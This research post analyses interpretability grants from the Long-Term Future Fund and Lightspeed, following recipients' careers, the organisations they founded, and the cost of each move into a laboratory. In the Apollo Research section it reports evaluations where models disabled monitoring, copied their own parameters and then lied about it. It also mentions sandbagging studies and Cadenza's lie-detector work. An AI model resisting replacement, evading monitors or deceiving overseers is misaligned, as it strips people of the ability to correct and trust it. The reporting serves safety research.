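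Counting only lead recipients leaves out people who were funded through a grant listed under someone else's name. The count of 29 therefore excludes Lisa Thiergart, Monte MacDiarmid and the unnamed members of Alexander Turner's team.

Surnames alone are also not enough to match Lightspeed's recipients to a laboratory's staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $13,300 for "Marks Runway Crowdfunding", which may or may not have gone to Sam Marks. The LTFF funded both an Avery Griffin and a Charlie Griffin.

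### Many recipients got another grant

Nine of the 29 received at least two grants, counting grants on other subjects.

| Recipient | First grant found | Other grants found |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | 2020, $30,000 | Two more before 2023, then four in 2023 |
| Logan Smith | January 2022, $40,000 | Further six-month stipends of $40,000 |
| Cindy Wu | May 2022, $5,000 | 2023, $5,004 |
| Jay Bailey | June 2022, $79,120 | 2023, $50,000 |
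| Ross Nordby | August 2022, $62,500 | 2023, $40,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022, $20,000 | 2023, $35,300 |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023, $50,000 | July 2023, $25,000 through Manifund |
| Bryce Meyer | Spring 2023, $50,000 | April 2024, $90,000; July 2025, $30,000 |
| Bilal Chughtai | Third quarter of 2023, $41,000 | August 2023, $48,084 |

Three Lightspeed recipients probably belong in the table too. Bergal and colleagues list $8,000 for Liam Carroll in February 2023 to write blog posts on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Lightspeed gave a Carroll $50,900 for work on developmental interpretability, which draws on that theory, so he is almost certainly the same person. The Jose whom Lightspeed funded may be Arun Jose, who had received $15,478 from the LTFF for four months of independent alignment research and study. The third is Nathaniel Monson,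 if Lightspeed's "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" grant was his. Including all three would raise the number to twelve, or 41% of the 29.

A second grant could mean that a fund liked the first results, that the recipient preferred independence, or that no laboratory had made an offer. It also doesn't rule out a laboratory job later.

For the other recipients, the grant lists mostly record plans. Zach Furman's grant was meant to give him research experience before he applied for a PhD, but the list doesn't show whether he started one. Jessica Rumbelow's first destination is clearer because her grant was seed money for a new organisation, Leap Laboratories.

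### Three careers

Turner had already received grants from the LTFF when he turned to interpretability. The fund gave him $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI designs would seek power over their surroundings, and another $30,000 in 2021 to work on how an AI could avoid unwanted side effects. In 2022 it gave him $31,500 to supplement his income from a research fellowship at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

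He received his first interpretability grant, the $115,411 for his team, in March 2023. The LTFF approved his year-long stipend in April and then paid for office space and help with publication. These seven awards total $496,911, including the money he shared. He had a university fellowship before most of the grants, so he did not simply move from independence to employment.

Bailey's first LTFF grant, in June 2022, paid $79,120 for work in machine learning for AI safety. In 2023 the fund gave him another $50,000 to work on Bloom's interpretability project. He had not joined a laboratory by then, and both men still depended on short-term funding.

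Meyer was still living at least partly on grants more than two years after his first. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* dates that grant to April 2023. He received a year-long stipend to maintain TransformerLens in April 2024, and $30,000 for the same library in July 2025 as "bridge funding", which normally covers a gap until longer-term money arrives. The three grants total $170,000, and the first two paid for eighteen months of work. If the April 2023 date is right, about six months passed between the end of the first stipend and the start of the second, though he may have had other income then.

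### The time from grant to job

The time it took a grantee to find a job depends heavily on which grant it is measured from. For Smith, it is about a year and a half longer when measured from his first LTFF stipend in January 2022 than from his 2023 grant for SAEs. Turner received his first grant more than two years before his first interpretability grant.

Counting from the first interpretability grant shows how quickly recipients joined a laboratory after they were first paid to do this research, but it leaves out the years some of them had already spent on grants for other subjects.

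Zhang's claim gives a rough idea of when Anthropic hired these people. He mentions the recent excitement about Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic released it in May 2024, so he was probably writing around the middle of that year. The LTFF's database lists its SAE grants under the third quarter of 2023, so any recipient he had in mind was hired within about a year of the grant. The offer could have come before a six-month stipend ran out or some months afterwards.

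### How missing people could change the rate

Anthropic reports that more than 35% of the fellows in its past cohorts joined the company. Calculating a comparable figure for the 29 grantees would require checking each one against laboratory author lists, paper affiliations and personal websites, and some would still be hard to find.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a check traced 15 of the 29 and found six working at laboratories. That would be 40% of the people traced, or 21% of all 29, assuming the other 14 had not moved to one. The 40% figure would probably be too high, because laboratories name their researchers on papers, while someone who left for an ordinary programming job may have no public page. The 21% figure would leave out anyone whose work at a laboratory was never published.

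The seven anonymous LTFF grants and Lightspeed's unnamed project could add as many as eight people to the 29. In the same example, the rate across all 37 would be 16% if none of the eight had joined a laboratory and 38% if all had.

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 LTFF grantees across all subjects asked the fund to leave out their names, and another 13 asked for no public report at all. It isn't clear whether including them would raise or lower the rate, since people hoping for a job in industry might prefer to keep this kind of funding private, but so might people who tried the field for a few months and left.

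## Which recipients founded or joined new organisations?

Three of the 29 named recipients founded or co-founded new organisations. Jessica Rumbelow used her LTFF grant to start Leap Laboratories, Joseph Bloom co-founded Decode Research, and Adam Shai, almost certainly the "Shai" in Lightspeed's table, co-founded Simplex. Liam Carroll worked with Timaeus, another new organisation, but wasn't on its staff when it launched. The people behind Apollo Research and Cadenza Labs also received LTFF money, but their grants are not included in the strict count of interpretability grants.

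| Organisation | Recipient and role | Grants to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Leap Laboratories | Jessica Rumbelow, co-founder | $195,000 (LTFF), to start the company |
| Decode Research | Joseph Bloom, co-founder | $50,000 (LTFF), $25,000 (Manifund), probably $52,000 (Lightspeed) |
| Simplex | Adam Shai, co-founder | Probably $75,500 (Lightspeed) |
| Timaeus | Liam Carroll, outside collaborator | $8,000 (LTFF), almost certainly $50,900 (Lightspeed) |
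| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder | $30,103 and $50,000 (LTFF) |
| Cadenza Labs | Kaarel Hänni's team | $167,480 (LTFF), shared by four people |

### From a stipend to an organisation

A typical founder had a result that other researchers were discussing and used it to get a seed grant for a year or less of work. Larger funders or investors provided money later.

The simplest example in the grant lists of a recipient founding an organisation comes from outside interpretability. The LTFF approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish, for six months of living costs and the expenses of starting a group on cybersecurity and AI risk. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the resulting organisation, Palisade Research, for $401,627 from Lightspeed and $164,000 from the Fund's own round.

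Many new groups used a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations for a project and handles the accounts. This lets the founders start work before they have their own charity. Timaeus's sponsor was Ashgro. Leap, as a company, could take money from investors, but investors expect a product that sells.

### Leap Laboratories

Rumbelow's result came from SERI MATS, where she and Matthew Watkins studied tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They found that some tokens made OpenAI's models behave strangely. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", originally a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, a model might give a completely different word or avoid the request, probably because the token was in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about it.

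Matthew Gray, who evaluated Rumbelow's application for the LTFF, wrote that he was excited about it mainly because of this work. He also thought the field needed model-agnostic methods, which work on any kind of model, and he liked that other people can easily check interpretability results. In his short note in the report by Bergal and colleagues, he didn't discuss whether she could run a company or whether anyone would buy its product. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a further $230,000, given mainly because an outside technical adviser recommended it. The two grants total $425,000.

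Rumbelow founded Leap Labs in 2023 with Jugal Patel, whose background was in finance and operations. In its launch post, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a model, ideally with its training data, and return a readable account of what the model had learned. The company expected to charge customers for access. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's entry for the LTFF grant, *Jessica Rumbelow*, this income was supposed to sustain long-term research.

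The launch post also mentioned using AI for scientific progress, which it called "an important side quest". One reader objected that basic insights into deep learning could make AI more capable as well as safer, and that this aim looked like possible "safety washing". The reply was that Leap meant only narrow systems, such as a model trained on one kind of scientific data, and the reader agreed that these worried him much less.

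Leap Labs turned its side project into its main business. A later job advertisement describes the company as a start-up that uses interpretability to speed up scientific discovery, and its profile for The AI Conference lists agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Customers now supply a dataset instead of a model. Leap's software, the Discovery Engine, trains its own models on the data, chooses the best one and searches it for patterns, such as a combination of two measurements that makes a disease much more likely.

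*Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) compared the engine with the models in five published studies. All nine authors worked at Leap.

| Subject of the study | Measure | Original model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Strength of concrete | Prediction error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Beliefs about climate change | R², average of four outcomes | 0.468 | 0.485 |
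| Ozone pollution | R², average of 15 outcomes | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model predicts, so 1 is perfect. The Discovery Engine did better on 19 of the 22 separate outcomes. The gains are tiny for hearing loss and climate beliefs, and the climate average is questionable because one original result is counted as an R² of 0.74 but described in the text as 74% accuracy.

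The result for concrete looks too good, because the error was more than 90% lower than that of a carefully tuned model. This could come from a real improvement, a difference in units, or test data leaking into training. The original study also ranked the concrete's age as the most important factor in its strength, while age was not among the Discovery Engine's top three. Foxabbott and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because a more accurate model has learned different patterns. But Leap Labs' *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* advises scientists to repeat an analysis with different models and check that the interpretations hold up, and by that standard the difference is a reason for caution.

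The hepatitis result shows the method's value better. High levels of one liver enzyme, AST, are a known sign of infection. The software found that the risk was especially high when a second enzyme, ALP, was between 50 and 66 units per litre, even though ALP in that range normally went with a lower risk. A doctor looking at one measurement at a time would miss this. It is only a correlation in one dataset, and somebody would have to check it on other patients.

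Leap was still doing interpretability research in mid-2025, but no longer the kind its charitable funders had paid for. None of the five studies involved a language model or a dangerous AI system.

### Timaeus and Liam Carroll

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to AI safety. Jesse Hoogland, a physicist who had taken part in MATS, was its executive director. Stan van Wingerden ran operations, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy, and the research programme came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.

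The blog posts that the LTFF had paid Carroll to write came out in June 2023, and Timaeus later listed them among the field's early work. He was not a founder of Timaeus, but its launch announcement lists him as an independent researcher under "Friends and Collaborators". Zach Furman, another LTFF grantee, is listed the same way. So Timaeus could work with at least two people whose living costs other funders had recently covered.

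The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's parameters give the same behaviour. The settings that solve a task well therefore form a whole region, and some regions have much more room in them than others. A number called the learning coefficient, λ, measures this, with a lower λ meaning more room. Given n training examples, the theory scores each region by roughly

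nL + λ log n

where L is the average error in that region, and the region with the lowest score wins. Suppose that solution B has an error 0.01 lower than solution A, but a λ that is 10 higher. B wins only when 0.01n is greater than 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. Below that number the roomier solution A is preferred, and above it the preference switches to B.

Timaeus calls this switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Its researchers look for such transitions during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. They hope that dangerous abilities also appear at recognisable moments, so that a developer might catch them as they form.

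The formula describes an ideal statistical learner, but real networks learn by making small adjustments to their parameters. Sudden drops in error are common, but they can have causes other than phase transitions. A reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had shown true phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. According to the reply, nobody had established this yet, but the evidence from toy models made the team reasonably confident. Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions are, or whether they are a good target for alignment research.

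One of its first papers, co-authored by Carroll and released in early 2024, found that small transformers learn to use information from their prompts in distinct stages, and that estimates of λ help show where one stage ends and the next begins. This supports the idea that training has stages, but it doesn't show that a dangerous ability would develop in a separate stage.

The first funding was $142,000 through Manifund, mainly from the regrantors Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS and was one of Timaeus's two advisers, so he knew the work well but was not a neutral judge of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then listed $29,400 from Lightspeed, all in the second tranche, and $426,000 from its own round.

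Even so, in February 2024 Timaeus had only enough money to last until October and was paying its staff "well below standard rates" for AI safety research. It later returned to Manifund with a proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, to extend its funding from six months to about a year.

A year later, Timaeus reported that it had grown from four people with $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025. It also planned to open an office in Berkeley or London and offered new staff visa sponsorship, which does not come with a stipend.

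But its newest researchers, like LTFF grantees, still relied on short-term funding. In January 2026 Timaeus advertised for contractors at $50–100 an hour. The jobs depended on grants lasting six months to a year, and it couldn't promise anything longer until it had more funding. The rate included about 30% extra because contractors got no health insurance or paid leave, in the middle of the 20–40% Oliver Habryka had suggested for the self-employed. Six months of full-time work would pay $52,000–$104,000, compared with the $40,000 Logan Smith received from the LTFF. Contractors also had weekly meetings, colleagues and a research lead.

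By then its researchers were studying models with up to 20 billion parameters. They were trying to find structure inside the models and to control what structure develops during training, for instance so that a model that scores answers doesn't reward their formatting. In July 2026 the group was still adding models to its page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 from the LTFF in February 2022 for "research on AI safety". Three months later he received $50,000 to test a programme encouraging promising people to enter the field. Neither grant description mentions interpretability. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research in London and became its chief executive.

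The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 table lists three amounts for Apollo that total $882,500: $277,169 from Lightspeed, $490,000 from the fund's own round, and $115,331 from Jaan Tallinn through a sister body called Survival and Flourishing .Com. A second $490,000, in brackets, is an early payment of the same money and is not included in the total. All of the money was for general support, so the amount that went to interpretability can't be worked out from the table.

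Apollo started with two main research programmes, one on interpretability and one that tested how models behave, in particular whether they would deceive the people in charge of them. Lucius Bushnaq, who had two LTFF grants for research on modularity, joined the interpretability team. In early 2025 he and his colleagues published a method that breaks a network's parameters into simple parts that each do one job. Sparse autoencoders break down a network's activity in a similar way, but they don't show how the network produces that activity.

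That team has since left Apollo. During 2025, Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, and continued the work there. Sharkey had co-founded Apollo and co-written the independent paper on sparse autoencoders. Apollo concentrated on its other programme.

Apollo Research is much better known for its model evaluations than for its interpretability work. In December 2024 its researchers gave several leading models a goal, then let them discover that their developers planned to replace them or wanted something different. Some of the models tried to switch off their monitoring or copy what they believed were their own parameters to another server, then denied it when questioned. The researchers found this by studying what the models wrote and did, without examining their activations. The tests were artificial, and some instructions told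 the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results show what the models could do but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

### Joseph Bloom and Decode Research

After Bloom switched from trajectory models to sparse autoencoders, he trained a set of them on GPT-2 Small and released them in early 2024, along with the software for training more. Other researchers could then start work without first training their own.

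Johnny Lin had meanwhile built Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature, read the text that activates it and see how amplifying it changes the model's output. Lin and Bloom formed Decode Research, a non-profit that maintained both the website and the software. Bloom still listed Decode Research as his affiliation in January 2025.

He then joined the UK government's AI Security Institute to lead a team that studies the internal workings of models. Among other subjects, the team studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Behavioural tests alone can miss this, so sandbagging is a natural use for interpretability. However, methods that work on a model trained to sandbag may not work on one that learned to do it by itself.

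Bloom went from a six-month stipend to a non-profit and then to a government job in about two years. He is a laboratory researcher in the broad sense, but a count limited to companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind would exclude him.

### Simplex and Cadenza Labs

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex with Paul Riechers, a physicist. Lightspeed's table gives only the grant's title, "Shai Interpretability Research", but it is safe to assume he was the recipient, because the surname is uncommon and he was moving into interpretability at the time.

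Their main result, published in 2024, is about what a transformer has to track to predict the next symbol. They generated sequences from a simple process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the rules of the process but can't see the states can only assign each state a probability, and should update all three after every symbol. Each set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal.

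Shai, Riechers and their colleagues trained a transformer on the sequences and used a linear map to find the same shape in its residual stream. The transformer had learned to represent the observer's uncertainty about the hidden states, although it was trained only to predict symbols. The method is far harder to apply to a commercial language model because nobody knows what the hidden states are in real text. Simplex was still active in August 2025, when Timaeus named it as a partner in a conference on theoretical alignment research in Berkeley.

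Cadenza Labs grew out of Hänni's SERI MATS team and continued working on the subject of its LTFF grant, finding a direction in a model's activations that represents truth. Other researchers had shown that the method the team first used could easily find the wrong direction. If half the questions ended with one random word and half with another, the method might find the direction that separated the two words, because that was the most prominent difference.

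In 2024 Walter Laurito, Hänni and three colleagues published a partial fix. They grouped similar activations into clusters and rescaled each cluster separately, so that a difference between clusters, such as the random word, no longer stood out. This made the method more accurate on questions with such distractions, but it still couldn't separate a model's own beliefs from its representation of someone else's, which is the harder problem. In late 2025 Cadenza released a large set of true and false answers by language models for testing lie detectors, and found that existing detectors missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader couldn't spot from the conversation alone.

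## Did the grants cause these moves, and was the money well spent?

The grants probably caused some of the moves into laboratories and new organisations, but no funder appears to have measured how many. If five recipients moved and the grants caused 30% of those moves, each move they caused cost about $1.5 million. That seems expensive, but the calculation assigns no value to the research itself. Reviews of the LTFF were broadly favourable, though none assessed its interpretability grants separately.

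### People who might have found jobs anyway

A grant caused a move only if the person wouldn't have made it without the money. This is hard to judge because the funds tried to choose people who were already doing well. Thomas Larsen backed Joseph Bloom because he had a finished piece of research and a good reference, which would also have impressed an employer.

Personal contacts mattered too. When Asya Bergal stepped down as the LTFF's chair, she described the fund's strengths and weaknesses in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023). Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, replied that managers had very little time and relied heavily on their own networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to succeed. The same contacts could have helped those applicants find jobs.

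Many recipients had also been through MATS. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, Linchuan Zhang (posting as Linch, 2024) argues that a grant lets MATS scholars do useful research and build a record for job applications. A grant could plausibly lead to a job this way, but MATS had already given these people a mentor, a project and often a reference. The laboratories were also hiring heavily, which may have done more than six months of LTFF money to help someone get an offer in 2024.

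In a few cases, the dates rule out part of the effect a grant could have had. Zhang and colleagues list two grants of $14,880, to Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, for research they had already done on what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure. A retroactive grant can't have caused the research, although it may keep a researcher in the field. Similarly, if Anthropic hired anyone because of the independent SAE manuscript of September 2023, the grants of October 2023 deserve little of the credit, and less than Logan Smith's earlier stipends.

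Other grants may have sped up a career without changing its direction. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, where he worked on technical questions in AI governance. He told the fund that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, and he graduated in March instead of June. He already had a perfect grade average and had led a student AI safety group, so he would probably have got a similar job without the grant, only a little later.

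In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, one LTFF manager guessed that more researchers were going to Anthropic because the LTFF was short of money and there were so few other jobs near AI safety. He knew of people who, simply because they wanted some security, were interviewing for Anthropic teams that make models more capable. If he was right, some recipients would have joined a laboratory sooner without a grant.

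### What a fair comparison would need

The best test would be a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the funding bar with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally good, so a later difference in their jobs would come mostly from the money.

The LTFF's managers scored applicants, which gave the fund most of the data it needed to estimate the effect of its grants. Because its threshold rose, an applicant who scored 2.7 would have received a grant in early 2023 but not that August, so the fund could compare funded and unfunded applicants with the same score. It would still have to find out where they were all working two or three years later.

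The small number of applicants is a problem. If 30% of the funded group and 20% of the rejected group joined a laboratory, the fund would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each, the standard error would be almost 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference. The LTFF received 825 applications on all subjects in the eleven months to March 2024, and only a small number can have been interpretability projects close to the bar for funding. To get enough people, it would have to combine several years of applications from all of technical AI safety.

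The rejected group would also include people who found money elsewhere. Lightspeed turned Bart Bussmann down, but he had already received an LTFF grant and went on to design new kinds of SAE. Another applicant, who worked on biosecurity, asked the LTFF for a year's stipend and found other funding for most of the year while the fund was still deciding. The fund paid the remaining $17,000.

Some applicants were rejected for reasons that didn't appear in their written applications. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warns that fairly well-known projects sometimes go unfunded for good reason. The LTFF had turned down projects that looked good at first, often because it had surprising private information about them. A new donor without that information may end up funding the projects that everyone else has sensibly avoided, which is the "adverse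 selection" of the title. A fair comparison would have to exclude anyone rejected for such reasons, for example because of doubts about their integrity.

Zhang's warning applies to all subjects and doesn't measure how grants turned out. Someone who replied to it questioned how much bad grants matter, comparing this kind of funding to investing in early-stage startups, where missing the one huge success is worse than paying for 99 failures.

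No funder appears to have published a comparison of applicants on either side of the bar, for interpretability or for anything else.

### The cost of an additional move

Without that comparison, the cost has to be worked out for a range of assumptions:

cost per additional move = total spending ÷ (number of moves × share caused by the grants)

The 42 grants found from January 2022 to September 2023 total about $2.20 million. The number of moves is much less certain. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired "some" of the LTFF's SAE researchers, which means at least two. Bloom, Jessica Rumbelow and Adam Shai, who co-founded new organisations, bring the minimum to five. The last row of the table is purely illustrative and assumes that about a third of the 29 named recipients moved.

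| Moves | Grants caused 10% | Grants caused 30% | Grants caused 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Anthropic only) | $11.0 million | $3.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 (with the three founders) | $4.4 million | $1.5 million | $730,000 |
| 10 (illustration) | $2.2 million | $730,000 | $370,000 |

If the grants deserve 30% of the credit for the five moves, the $2.20 million produced one and a half additional people. Finding more moves would lower the cost per additional person, while including grants that the LTFF kept private would raise it. The share of credit must have varied from person to person. Rumbelow's $195,000 was meant to start Leap Laboratories, so it probably deserves more credit for that company than a stipend does for a job offer months later.

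Counting only the successes makes the grants look cheaper, but the LTFF couldn't have known in 2022 which recipients would do well. The SAE paper's three lead authors received about $224,000 from the fund over the years. If the grants get 30% of the credit for two hires, the cost is about $373,000 per hire attributed to them. However, the two hires may not both be among these authors.

Anthropic's fellowship offers a rough comparison. Its current pay and computing budget come to about $127,000 per fellow, and more than 35% of past fellows joined the company, so each hire costs about $360,000. The grants cost about $440,000 per move, counting five moves. Neither figure accounts for people who would have found such jobs anyway. The fellowship's figure also leaves out the mentors' time, and the grants' figure relies on a list of moves that is probably incomplete.

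All these costs are based on the assumption that the research was worth nothing. Linch estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work at typical stipends, so $2.20 million would pay for about 22 years. If that research was worth half what it cost, the middle figure in the table falls from $1.5 million to $730,000 per additional move.

### Did charity train staff for rich companies?

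Donors gave to the LTFF to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and some of their money helped people prepare for jobs at companies that build it. Anthropic could afford to train its own researchers, but it could instead wait for someone to produce good work on a stipend and then make an offer, while the donors bore the cost of those who didn't produce good work.

In the LessWrong exchange, one LTFF manager said readers might think the fund does harm because some grantees go on to Anthropic or DeepMind. He thought safety work at a large laboratory was a good idea, though he said reasonable people could disagree, and he was fairly opposed to taking other jobs there. He thought much depended on how much of the companies' safety work was "safety-washing", which makes a company look responsible without making its models safer.

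A common defence of these moves is that the laboratories have the largest models, and making interpretability work on the most capable systems does require some researchers inside these companies. An outsider couldn't have produced Golden Gate Claude, for example, because that required access to the internals of Anthropic's own model. But the need for researchers at these companies doesn't explain why a charity should pay to prepare them.

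Another defence is that published work remains available to everyone, whoever employs the researcher later. This is true of the SAE paper, TransformerLens and the SAEs that Bloom released for GPT-2 Small. Anthropic also published *Towards Monosemanticity*. But 17 of the 23 named LTFF interpretability grants from May 2023 to March 2024 have no public output in the records used here, and a company decides how much of a new employee's work to publish.

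Some recipients stayed outside AI companies. Bloom went to the UK government, Shai co-founded Simplex, and Bryce Meyer was still maintaining TransformerLens on a grant in 2025. Linch thinks such people are valuable because AI companies fund a large fraction of technical safety research, and outsiders may be more willing to say when a company is acting irresponsibly. He adds that people who hope for a job at a company may be less inclined to criticise it.

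That last point also applies to the LTFF's own grantees. The fund can't fully rely on them as independent critics while offering its grants as a way to build a track record for job applications. A researcher halfway through a six-month stipend, with no guaranteed income afterwards, has a reason not to annoy a possible employer.

Some of the grant money may eventually return to philanthropy as donations from former grantees at Anthropic. When Caleb Parikh announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), he wrote that funders were looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give. However, there is no public record of gifts from these former grantees, and in 2023 a manager said that the LTFF had received little from employees of the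 big laboratories.

The objection is stronger now than in 2022. Anthropic pays for this kind of training itself, so a charity has less reason to do so.

### Could interpretability speed up AI?

People who understand how a network works may also find ways to improve it. They might spot wasted computation or bad training data. They might also make a model easier to control and therefore easier to sell, as Zhang worried activation addition would. The grants did harm if they sped up AI more than they made it safer.

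The LessWrong exchange began when a prospective donor wrote that they would have given $300,000–400,000 that day if they hadn't suspected that AI safety was a front for advancing AI. In their summary of the discussion, Zhang and colleagues say that the fund is "unable to provide strong assurances" on this point, though Zhang thought the managers who commented were more negative or uncertain than the fund's median manager.

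One manager doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% sure that an action meant to improve the long-term future does more good than harm. He compared a grantmaker's decisions to slightly favourable coin tosses. With a hundred independent tosses that each have a 60% chance of a good result, the good results outnumber the bad about 97% of the time. But if the grants all depend on the same assumption about AI, they could all turn out badly, and the chance of success is back to 60%. One terrible grant could also outweigh everything else. He admitted that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well enough to name the ten worst.

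Another manager, who worked at the model-testing group ARC Evals, was less worried about accidental harm. He argued that, except for applied research on training models with human feedback, nearly all the safety community's advances in AI came from people directly trying to make AI more capable. He also guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that only helps by accident. If so, the 22 years of work that these grants could have paid for would have advanced AI about as much as one person trying to advance it would in two years.

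None of the documented research clearly made AI more capable. When Hoagy Cunningham and his colleagues replaced part of a model's activity with their sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model got worse at predicting text. Open Philanthropy observed in 2025 that methods using a model's internals had rarely beaten simpler ones. That weakens the objection that the research made AI more capable, but it also weakens the case that it made AI safer.

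Steering methods are more of a concern because a company could use them in a product. Leap Laboratories turned its interpretability research into a commercial product, but that product trains narrow models on scientific data. Harm from what recipients did after joining a laboratory is much harder to rule out, because a company has good commercial reasons to keep improvements to its models secret.

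### Reviews of the LTFF

The most direct check on what LTFF grantees achieved is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which reviewed 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant should have achieved.

| Outcome | Grants | Sum |
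|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%. The first two rows make up 41% of the money but 48% of the grants, or 65% of the grants for which he found enough information. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He followed up on some grantees with little online presence and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

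He also found that people with prior experience in what they proposed to do were significantly more successful. That supports the LTFF's preference for applicants with a track record, but it also makes it harder to know how much the money contributed to their success.

Sempere kept most of his assessments private to avoid hurting the grantees. The two he published cover Robert Miles's videos on AI safety and a community centre in Moscow, so neither is about interpretability. The grants he assessed also date from several years before the interpretability boom, when different people ran the fund.

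Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, assessed how the LTFF worked rather than what its grantees achieved. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. The reviewers knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. They recommended the LTFF and gave it half the budget of Giving What We Can's new fund for that purpose, but found no clear reason to prefer it to Longview's Longtermism Fund, which got the other half.

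They criticised the LTFF for replying slowly and keeping thin records of why it had made grants. They spent an average of about ten working days on each organisation they reviewed that year, including planning and correspondence. Their published findings on the LTFF don't mention interpretability. In *Effective Altruism Funds* (2026), Giving What We Can declined to extend the recommendation to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because it has new managers and a slightly different purpose. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

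Bergal's verdict on the LTFF was positive, but she thought it had grown too fast and that its culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, with managers who generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week. By then only one manager looked closely at most applications, with Bergal as a second reader.

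abergal names seven grants or grantees that stood out as great, including SERI MATS, Robert Miles and the podcast AXRP. None is an independent interpretability researcher, although she was writing in August 2023, a month before the SAE manuscript came out. She had also stopped requiring detailed public reports so that managers could spend more time making grants. She still thought this was a good trade, but it is one reason why so little is known about the results.

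When the fund closed, EA Funds called it "highly impactful" and counted more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Excluding Lightspeed's grants, the interpretability total is about $1.67 million, roughly 5% of that sum. EA Funds expects most grants of this kind to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional big success to make up for the others.

If that is right, one outstanding result matters more than the average cost of a move. The SAE paper is the obvious candidate, but Anthropic published almost the same method within weeks. Without the grants, researchers would still have had the method, but less early evidence that it worked on models with more than one layer.
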